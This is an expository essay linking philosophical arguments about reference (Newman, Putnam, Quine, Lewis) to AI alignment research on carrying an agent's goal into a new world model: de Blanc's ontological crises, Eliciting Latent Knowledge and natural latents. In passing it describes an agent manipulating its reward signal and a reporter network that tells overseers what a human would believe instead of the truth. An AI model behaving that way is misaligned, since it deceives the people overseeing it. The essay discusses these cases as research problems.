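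The user still has to know which tasks correspond. GAMA gets this information from its task labels, and a wrong label can be as harmful as a wrong anchor. For example, pairing "reach B" with "reach cell 4" would select the mirror image and place the goal A at cell 5.

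## The philosophical case that structure does not fix reference

Anchors, labels and demonstrated tasks all supply information that the structure of two domains lacks. Since the 1920s, philosophers have argued about whether language needs similar information to fix reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. They ask whether someone who knew which sentences are true and how they are logically connected would also know what the words in them refer to.

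### Why structure alone says so little

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that perception lets us infer only the structure of the external world. We can infer, for example, that the physical causes of musical notes form a series that corresponds to pitch, but not what those causes are like in themselves. Philosophers call this view structural realism. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman objected that this view leaves us knowing almost nothing about the external world.

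Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation R holds between members of the first exactly when a relation S holds between their partners. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line joining each pair who know each other. The objects and relations in one system need not resemble those in the other.

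Suppose we know only that some unspecified relation gives the world a certain structure, such as a ring of four. Four people form a ring when each knows exactly two of the others. But any four things have this structure under some relation. For example, we can define a relation that holds between a spoon and a river, the river and a comet, the comet and a church, and the church and the spoon, but between no other pairs. We can do the same for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. On Russell's view, therefore, we could learn only how many things the world contains.

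Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, restate the objection in modern terms. Write a scientific theory as θ(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for theoretical terms such as "electron". Russell's view replaces the theory with its Ramsey sentence,

∃T θ(O, T),

which says only that some properties and relations play the theoretical roles. They stress that the difficulty remains even after one has settled which objects the theory is about, because one must still choose among the relations on those objects.

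A structural realist can reply that an arbitrary list of pairs is not the kind of relation that counts. Newman calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, but he shows that excluding such relations doesn't help. Suppose a relation links an event named a to each of three others, named α, β and γ. Defined only by listing those pairs, it is fictitious, but the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs and is not fictitious. Demopoulos and Friedman show more generally that if a non-fictitious relation with the required structure exists anywhere, one can use it to define another on the objects in question.

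Russell could instead require that the relation be important. Newman argued that we cannot judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it connects, and he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be causally adjacent. A statement about the structure that this relation produces is substantial, but Russell would have to give up his claim that we know only structure.

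### Permuting three animals

Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to language. His permutation argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) shows that one can change what words refer to without changing the truth of any sentence. Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013) illustrates it with Ajax and Betty, who are cats, and Chad, who is not. To add a second predicate, suppose that Chad chases Ajax, Ajax chases Betty, and there is no other chasing.

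Let π be the permutation that sends Ajax to Betty, Betty to Chad, and Chad to Ajax. Each name now refers to the image under π of the animal it usually names, and each predicate applies to the images of the animals it usually applies to.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax, Betty | Betty, Chad |
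| "chases" | Chad → Ajax, Ajax → Betty | Ajax → Betty, Betty → Chad |

"Ajax is a cat" is still true, because "Ajax" now refers to Betty and "is a cat" applies to her. "Betty is a cat" is still true, because "Betty" now refers to Chad and the predicate also applies to Chad. "Chad is a cat" is still false, because "Chad" now refers to Ajax and the predicate no longer applies to Ajax. "Chad chases Ajax" is true because the new list for "chases" contains the pair Ajax → Betty, and "Ajax chases Betty" is true because the list contains Betty → Chad. The other seven sentences of this form remain false. General sentences also keep their truth values. "A cat chases a cat" used to be true because of Ajax and Betty, and is now true because of Betty and Chad.

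All six permutations π of the three animals, including the one that leaves every animal in place, make the same sentences true. If a relation R holds between x and y, the relation that replaces R holds between π(x) and π(y), so π(x) completely takes over the role of x.

Knowing what would be true in other circumstances does not obviously fix reference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) explains that Putnam defines "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\* in the actual world, yet in every possible world "a cat\* is on a mat\*" has the same truth value as "a cat is on a mat". Button describes Vann McGee's objection that a name must refer to the same object in every world where that object exists. This requirement rules out many permutations, because different worlds contain different objects.

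Putnam considered it absurd that "cat" might really refer to cherries, and he used this result to argue against a strong form of realism, which holds that truth is a correspondence between our words and a world of largely mind-independent objects.

W. V. Quine makes a related point about ontology, the objects a theory is committed to. A proxy function f replaces every object with another, one to one, and each predicate then applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses an example in which f sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, and the moon to London. "London" now refers to Everest, and "is foggy" applies to the proxies of foggy things, so "London is foggy" is true under exactly the same conditions as before. The proxies can also be very different kinds of things from the originals.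 For example, f could send London to the number 1, Everest to 2, the moon to 3, and each number n to n + 3.

Quine held that such a change doesn't affect any of the evidence for translating a language, since speakers accept the same sentences in the same circumstances and draw the same inferences. He concluded that reference is inscrutable. Reynolds disagrees about the evidence. A person who came to believe that Everest does not exist could still accept "London is foggy", but would reject a translation that mentions London's proxy. This is a good objection to Quine's account of evidence, but it doesn't affect the formal result, because the two sentences still agree in truth value.

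### Contact, natural classes and "just more theory"

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that Putnam's argument depends on assuming we could introduce our whole vocabulary at once, with every word referring to whatever makes our total theory true. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to something. If we introduced every word this way at once, almost any consistent theory would be true of almost any world with enough things in it. Lewis, who notes that Newman had anticipated the argument, concludes that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain reference.

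According to causal theories, the missing constraint on reference is causal contact with things. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries generally do not, so an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries is wrong. Button points out that if numbers have no effects, causal contact can't fix which number a word refers to, so one can still permute the numbers. Button adds that it is also notoriously hard to say which of the many causes of a word's use determine its reference.

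Lewis prefers a constraint on the referents themselves. Most classes of things are arbitrary, and only a few follow objective similarities in nature. His example of a poor referent is an object made of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A class is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. The correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what we say, much as the simplicity account of image translation favours the simplest map that still matches the target distribution.

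Appealing to naturalness would also answer the objection to Russell, since a world with enough things in it may still contain no *natural* relation with structure W. But this answer requires accepting, as an objective feature of the world, something close to the importance that Newman called absurd. Button adds that nothing guarantees a single most natural interpretation.

Putnam answered every such proposal by calling it "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "The name 'Ajax' comes from contact with Ajax". On the permuted interpretation, the last word refers to Betty. But we can also reinterpret "comes from contact with" so that it links each name to π(x), where x is the animal that people actually met. The sentence is then true, and "Ajax" still refers to Betty. We can reinterpret "natural" in the same way.

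Lewis replies, as Michael Devitt had, that this misunderstands the constraint. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint, not just make the sentence stating it true. The people who introduced the name met Ajax, so an interpretation on which the name refers to Betty breaks the causal constraint, however we reinterpret the sentence. Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep asking what fixes the reference of "contact", and that every answer will use more words. He thinks this shows only that the rules of debate favour the sceptic, since the answer may still be correct.

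Michael Resnik supports this reply with a result from logic. Putnam's move works only if every condition on an interpretation has an equivalent statement within the theory. But a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. So no statement within the theory is equivalent to the condition that an interpretation make all of the theory's sentences true.

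The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that Lewis and Resnik are right, but leaves open whether newer defences of Putnam, including Button's, succeed. Putnam later changed his mind. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quote his 2015 statement that his early paper *Realism and Reason* "was wrong" to deny that an ideal theory could be false.

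### Holding the relations fixed

None of these philosophers discusses learned maps, so the comparison with them is an inference from the definitions. Putnam's argument applies the permutation of the animals to the predicates as well as the names. If "is a cat" and "chases" instead keep their usual meanings and only the names change reference, "Chad is a cat" becomes true, because "Chad" now refers to Ajax, who is a cat. With the predicates fixed, the only one of the six permutations that preserves every truth value is the one that leaves every animal in place.

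When the predicates are fixed, a permutation preserves all truth values only if it is an automorphism. If Chad chased both cats, Ajax and Betty, and the cats ignored each other, exchanging the two cats would be an automorphism, so we could swap their names without changing the predicates.

Putnam's argument is more general because it needs no symmetry. In the five-cell corridor, it covers all 120 ways of matching numbers with letters. For example, one can swap cells 1 and 2 and redefine "one step apart" to match. A learner that must preserve the recorded steps can't redefine that relation, so only the intended map and its mirror image remain. The learning results concern this harder case, in which the relations are fixed and more than one map still fits.

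Some training objectives fix less than others. When all five cells are equally frequent, distribution matching is close to the situation Newman described, because it then uses little more than the number of items. Dynamics consistency fixes the transitions, but the learner can usually choose how to translate the actions, and the mirror image is possible only because of that choice.

The replies to Putnam differ in how much they would help such a learner. Naturalness can rule out gerrymandered relations, but an automorphism leaves every predicate applying to the same things, so each predicate is as natural as before. For example, neither end of the corridor is a more natural referent for "cell 1" than the other. Knowing a relation directly doesn't help if the relation is symmetric. Causal contact can help because it connects a particular word with a particular thing, much as an anchor connects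 an item with its counterpart.

The distinction between making a description true and conforming to a constraint also applies here. A user might describe the goal as "the cell where moving left leaves the agent in place". The mirror image translates this as "the cell where q leaves the agent in place", which is true of E, the wrong end, so the description fits the wrong map as well as the right one. Requiring the map to send cell 1 to A rules out the mirror image. The description would also rule it out if the learner already knew that left means p, just as the detective's description works because its words already refer.

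## Carrying a goal into a new world model

The mirror-image map of the corridor puts the goal at the wrong end, but a person who knows the corridor can spot the mistake. An agent that replaces its own model of the world may need the same kind of map, from the old model to the new one, with nobody to check it. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to every state in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a model with different states, the function assigns them no numbers, and the agent can't tell which outcomes to aim for. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

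In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses a classical model of physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly separate objects, so the old definition of temperature doesn't apply as it stands.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people usually want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. The alternative is to translate the utility function into the new model. Any translation method raises three questions: whether a symmetric rival fits as well as the intended map, what happens when the new model splits or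 drops an old category, and what information the method uses besides structure.

### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading given the current state. The old and new models may have different states, but they have the same actions and readings, because these depend on the agent's body, not its beliefs.

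A map φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of the new state is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. If φ sends a new state half to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0, for example, the new state is worth 0.5. A second map, ψ, goes from the old model to the new one. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.)

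De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. To get such a map, de Blanc requires each model to be able to simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get what the new model predicts directly. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, φ and ψ minimise

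Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. (In the printed formula, the sizes of the matrices in the last two terms don't match, so the version here follows de Blanc's description in words.) When a model is deterministic, D is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gives to what really happens. Giving it a probability of zero costs infinitely much.

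### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tests the method on a single example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, though there is a weak case for the cell before it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

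A hill-climbing program started from ten random pairs of maps found several local optima, so the search can fail here too. In the best result, φ sends the two cells at each end of the new corridor to the two cells at the same end of the old one. It sends the new middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc wanted.

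The criterion rewards blending the middle cell. If φ sent it wholly to old cell 2, the old model would predict that one step left leads to the left end. The agent actually arrives at new cell 2, so the penalty would be infinite unless ψ also blurred the left end. But blending everything scores badly. With natural logarithms, the total is about 6.9 for the published maps and about 36.3 for maps that spread every state evenly over the whole other model.

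A mirrored map does far worse than either. It sends the new left end to the old right end, where the old model predicts that the agent will see the right end. The agent sees the left end instead, so the penalty is infinite. The actions also rule out this map, because "left" has to mean "left" in both models. If the agent could see only whether it was at an end, and the learner were free to match "left" with "right", the mirrored map would score exactly as well as the published one. The shared readings and actions therefore serve as the anchors that exclude the mirror image in this example, since the structure of the states alone would allow it.

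The agent's readings can't help identify the right map for something that never affects them. Suppose a coin lies in a box that the agent can't open, and the goal is for the coin to show heads. The new model also has two states for the coin, under new names. The intended map and the map that swaps heads with tails both score zero. A half-and-half blend of the two scores 2.77 if waiting is the only action, so the criterion rejects the blend but not the swap. If the agent could open the box and look, the tie would disappear.

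If the goal had been old cell 2, new cell 2 would be worth 1 and the new middle cell would be worth 0.503. These values are a reasonable compromise for a category that the new model has split, but they don't show what the programmer wanted. The programmer may have meant "one step from the left end", which excludes the middle cell, or "left of centre but not at the end", which raises a question that didn't arise in the old model.

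De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also doesn't cover agents whose sensors or motors change, a change that would remove the anchors.

### Goals about high-level things

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss ontological crises in agents that are part of the world and much smaller than it. Such an agent can't model every particle, so it needs high-level models with objects such as tables and chairs. It then has to move between levels of description that don't match perfectly and may contradict each other.

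Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. These values can survive a radical change in a person's knowledge of the low level, because that change can leave the high level intact. For example, people still knew what a warm room was after quantum mechanics was discovered. On this view, de Blanc's thermostat agent got into trouble because it defined temperature in terms of atoms. It could have kept temperature as a high-level quantity and revised its low-level model.

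That is a good answer for categories that the new physics splits into finer parts. It doesn't apply when the high level itself changes, and Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would like to be able to address that case. They also don't give a procedure for linking the levels, and until someone does, a symmetric rival remains possible.

They also describe the problem from the perspective of a more capable helper. An AI system that tries to help a toddler may see that the toddler's goals depend on a picture of the world that makes no sense. It then has to respect those goals even though it can't take them literally.

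### Pointing at something in another mind's model

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "ontology identification" for the problem of locating a goal in a model that nobody has seen yet. His standard example is an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. A programmer can define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but the AI may come to describe the world in terms that the programmer didn't foresee. De Blanc starts with two models that someone can write down, whereas in Yudkowsky's problem the AI learns the new model, and people may not understand its parts.

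Even in a simple case, a goal can become ambiguous when the new model splits one of the old model's categories. If the old model treats carbon as one substance and the new one distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-13, the old goal doesn't specify whether diamond made of carbon-13 counts. Matching the models can show that both isotopes behave much like the old model's carbon, but it can't determine whether the difference between them matters to the goal.

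The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) treats the problem as one of training. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might replace the diamond and fool the cameras, but the AI's internal state might still reveal the theft. People train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that internal state. The intended reporter translates the information in that state into an answer. Another possible reporter predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

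Both reporters answer every training question correctly as long as people know the right answers, and they differ only where people would be wrong. The rival reporter resembles the maps that survive a badly chosen anchor, because more labels of the same kind don't exclude it, although it is not a symmetry of the vault. The report considers further preferences, such as for simpler or faster reporters, and describes cases where each would still select the wrong reporter.

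The pointers problem, which John Wentworth posed in 2020, arises because human values depend on latent variables, which are things in a person's model that the person doesn't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. To pursue those values, an AI has to find which variables in its own model correspond to these latent variables, if any do. If a person wants a ghost to rest in peace, a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to the ghost. De Blanc's φ would still return a utility, because it must map every new state into the old model. A large remaining mismatch might serve as a warning, but the utility alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

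### Natural latents

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows that there might in principle be no faithful translation between a neural network's concepts and a person's, though it doesn't expect this. It proposes natural latents as a way to establish a translation in at least some cases, and lists the pointers problem as one application. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the fullest statement of the theory. They ask when one agent can be sure that a latent variable in its model is a function of the latent variables in another agent's model, whatever those turn out to be.

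Both agents, Alice and Bob, predict two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either quantity alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their example is a gas at equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk carry almost no information about those of the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

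The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable Λ_A also satisfies redundancy, it is a function of Bob's variable Λ_B. The proof is short in the exact case, where redundancy means that Λ_A equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ_B, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so each value of Λ_B determines one value of Λ_A.

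The converse also holds, so Alice can get the guarantee only this way. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. He might instead use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements give redundancy.

The theorem deals well with split categories, where several of Bob's states correspond to one of Alice's. Bob may describe the gas by the position and speed of every molecule, or using physics that Alice doesn't know. As long as his variables account for everything that the two chunks have in common, they determine the temperature, even if he has no word for it. A goal about temperature therefore has a definite value in each of Bob's states. For de Blanc's thermostat agent, the theorem goes beyond the advice to keep temperature as a high-level quantity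 by giving a reason why the new physics must contain it.

A category that isn't natural has no such protection. If Alice's variable includes something that at most one of the two observations reveals, Bob's model may lack it entirely.

### The observations are the anchors

Wentworth and Lorell present the result as a reply to Quine's point that models with the same predictions can have completely different internal structures. They also cite the apparent convergence of neural networks' representations as a sign that shared concepts are common. But the theorem relies on both agents referring to the same observations, and does not match two structures as a Gromov-Wasserstein solver does.

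Suppose a lamp is lit at either the left or the right end of a symmetrical hall, with equal probability, and two photographs show it. Alice's latent variable has the values "left" and "right", and Bob's has the values 0 and 1. Comparing the variables' frequencies leaves two possible translations. The photographs show which translation is correct, because Bob's variable is 0 for exactly the photographs that Alice would call "left".

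Suppose that Bob's camera reverses every picture and nobody has told Alice. If the hall looks the same in a mirror, the two agents still give the same probability to every picture, so comparing their predictions reveals no error. But translating through the pictures turns "left" into "right". The theorem therefore requires X₁ and X₂ each to stand for the same event in both models, as well as matching probabilities. Every possible observation then serves as an anchor, and the theorem extends the match from the observations to the variables behind them. A reader's review of an earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, makes the similar general point that people can connect very different world models through the variables and substructures the models share.

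When a single agent changes its world model, it is reasonable to assume that the old and new models share observations, since the agent's sensors usually stay the same. De Blanc also makes this assumption. For a person and an AI, the assumption requires at least some data that both can inspect and divide up in the same way.

The choice of observations also determines which concept carries over. If X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two vault cameras and a thief can fool both at once, the natural latent is whatever the cameras show together, not the diamond. Adding a scale under the diamond might help, until the thief learns to fool the scale. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors can't determine even approximately. The coin in the sealed box is the extreme case, since no observation gives any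 information about it.

### Small errors and small disagreements

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, or average uncertainty. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med, and either observation determines Alice's variable with an error of at most ε_red, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains when Bob's is known.

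In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch determines the majority in the first with an error of about 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Since the flips are independent once the bias is known, the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The bound is an average, so it can miss a mistake in a rare case, as the neighbour scores did with the stove. A situation that occurs one time in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 bits to the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, even if the translation there is guesswork.

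A more serious limit is that the bound requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, even though it tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can happen when their predictions differ. In its example, a cable carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the cable reproduces the message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is an empty variable, each with an error of around a billionth of a bit.

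Opinions differ on how serious this is. One reader replied that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, so their concepts ought to differ. Another pointed out that a short scientific paper can rightly overturn a researcher's picture of the brain. Both points are fair, but they imply that the theorem can't be relied on to carry a goal across such a change. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls the problem the main remaining loophole and adds that the agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment. This would make their predictions agree, but an agent with a goal about the message would still have to decide what that goal meant if the cable turned out to be broken.

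Ontological crises often begin with this kind of disagreement, because an agent usually replaces a model that has predicted badly. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that three steps right from the left end lead to the right end, and the new model predicts that they don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two models as a whole. The goal of being at the right end still carries over, because the agent can tell from one observation whether it is there. One observation isn't enough for a goal such as "be in old cell 2", and the middle cells were the ones de Blanc's map had to blend.

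In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter argued that if approximate agreement were enough, even a superintelligence would need concepts that map approximately onto human ones wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. Someone replying from the authors' side accepted the reasoning but repeated that the theorems don't always hold when agreement is only approximate. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all possible programs, does hold in that case.

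### How much noise a shared concept can bear

Two posts from the summer of 2026 relate natural latents to older results in information theory. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how fragile the exact conditions are. For example, a fair coin flip and a copy that is replaced by a new random flip 1% of the time share 0.955 bits of information, but no variable other than a constant is a function of each alone, so no exact natural latent exists. The approximate theorem still applies, though, because if the original flip serves as Λ, the copy determines it with an error of only 0.045 bits.

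Continuous quantities are less forgiving. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two views of the same scene that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. Suppose a concept explains everything that the views have in common. Someone who sees only one view then always lacks some information about the concept that the other view would add. The smallest possible amount per view is

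½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

At a correlation of 0.5, this amount is 0.29 bits, more than the 0.21 bits that the views share. At 0.9, it is 0.46 bits, while the views share 1.20 bits. It approaches half a bit as the views become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. The amount is considerably smaller if the concept can leave a little of the agreement between the views unexplained.

The post concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. For many goals, the difference would be harmless. In the post's example of a die with an unknown bias, Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she has already seen. If her estimate is already accurate to a thousandth, making it 1.4 times as accurate will rarely change a decision.

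The 2025 theorem also requires an observation to determine the latent variable almost completely. A stochastic natural latent is a weaker kind that may contain extra randomness. It requires only that each observation adds no information about the latent once the other is known. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data. A 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, argued that a deterministic latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in the proof.

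Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, proved the result with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. For two observations with finitely many values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant C times that of any stochastic one. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Readers soon reduced it to 96 and found that it can't be lower than 1.948. If C is 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost no help with a yes-or-no concept. If C were 2, that limit would be 0.02 bits.

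### Many concepts at once

A new world model may divide up concepts differently from the old one. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with this case. It labels each latent variable by the set of observations to which it contributes. A model scores well if, for every group of observations, the latent variables that contribute to it contain little more information than the observations.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, illustrate the score with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates all the points from one long code scores badly, because even a single point depends on the whole code. A model with separate variables for the position of each group, the position of each cluster and the clusters' common shape scores much better. If two models have perfect scores, each variable and the more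 general ones above it are together a function of their counterparts in the other model. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case of this result with a single variable behind all the observations.

With imperfect scores, the variables in two models need not match one to one. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which they do, and weaker conditions under which a small set of variables in one model determines each variable in the other. Its example is a random walk that moves up or down by one at every step. One model summarises the walk by its position at certain steps, and the other uses different steps.

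Suppose the old model records the walk's position at step 50, the new one records it at steps 40 and 60, and the goal is to be above zero at step 50. If the walk is at 8 at step 40 and at 6 at step 60, its position at step 50 averages 7 with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the agent has almost certainly met its goal. If the recorded positions are 2 and −2, the agent can't tell from the new model whether it has. The old category has no single counterpart in the new model, but the goal still has a probability in every case, and the agent can tell when that probability is too close to one half to act on.

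Condensation excludes many symmetric rivals the same way natural latents do. Swapping two of the four clusters might leave the overall pattern of points unchanged, but it would assign the wrong centre to the seventh point, which is the same observation in both models.
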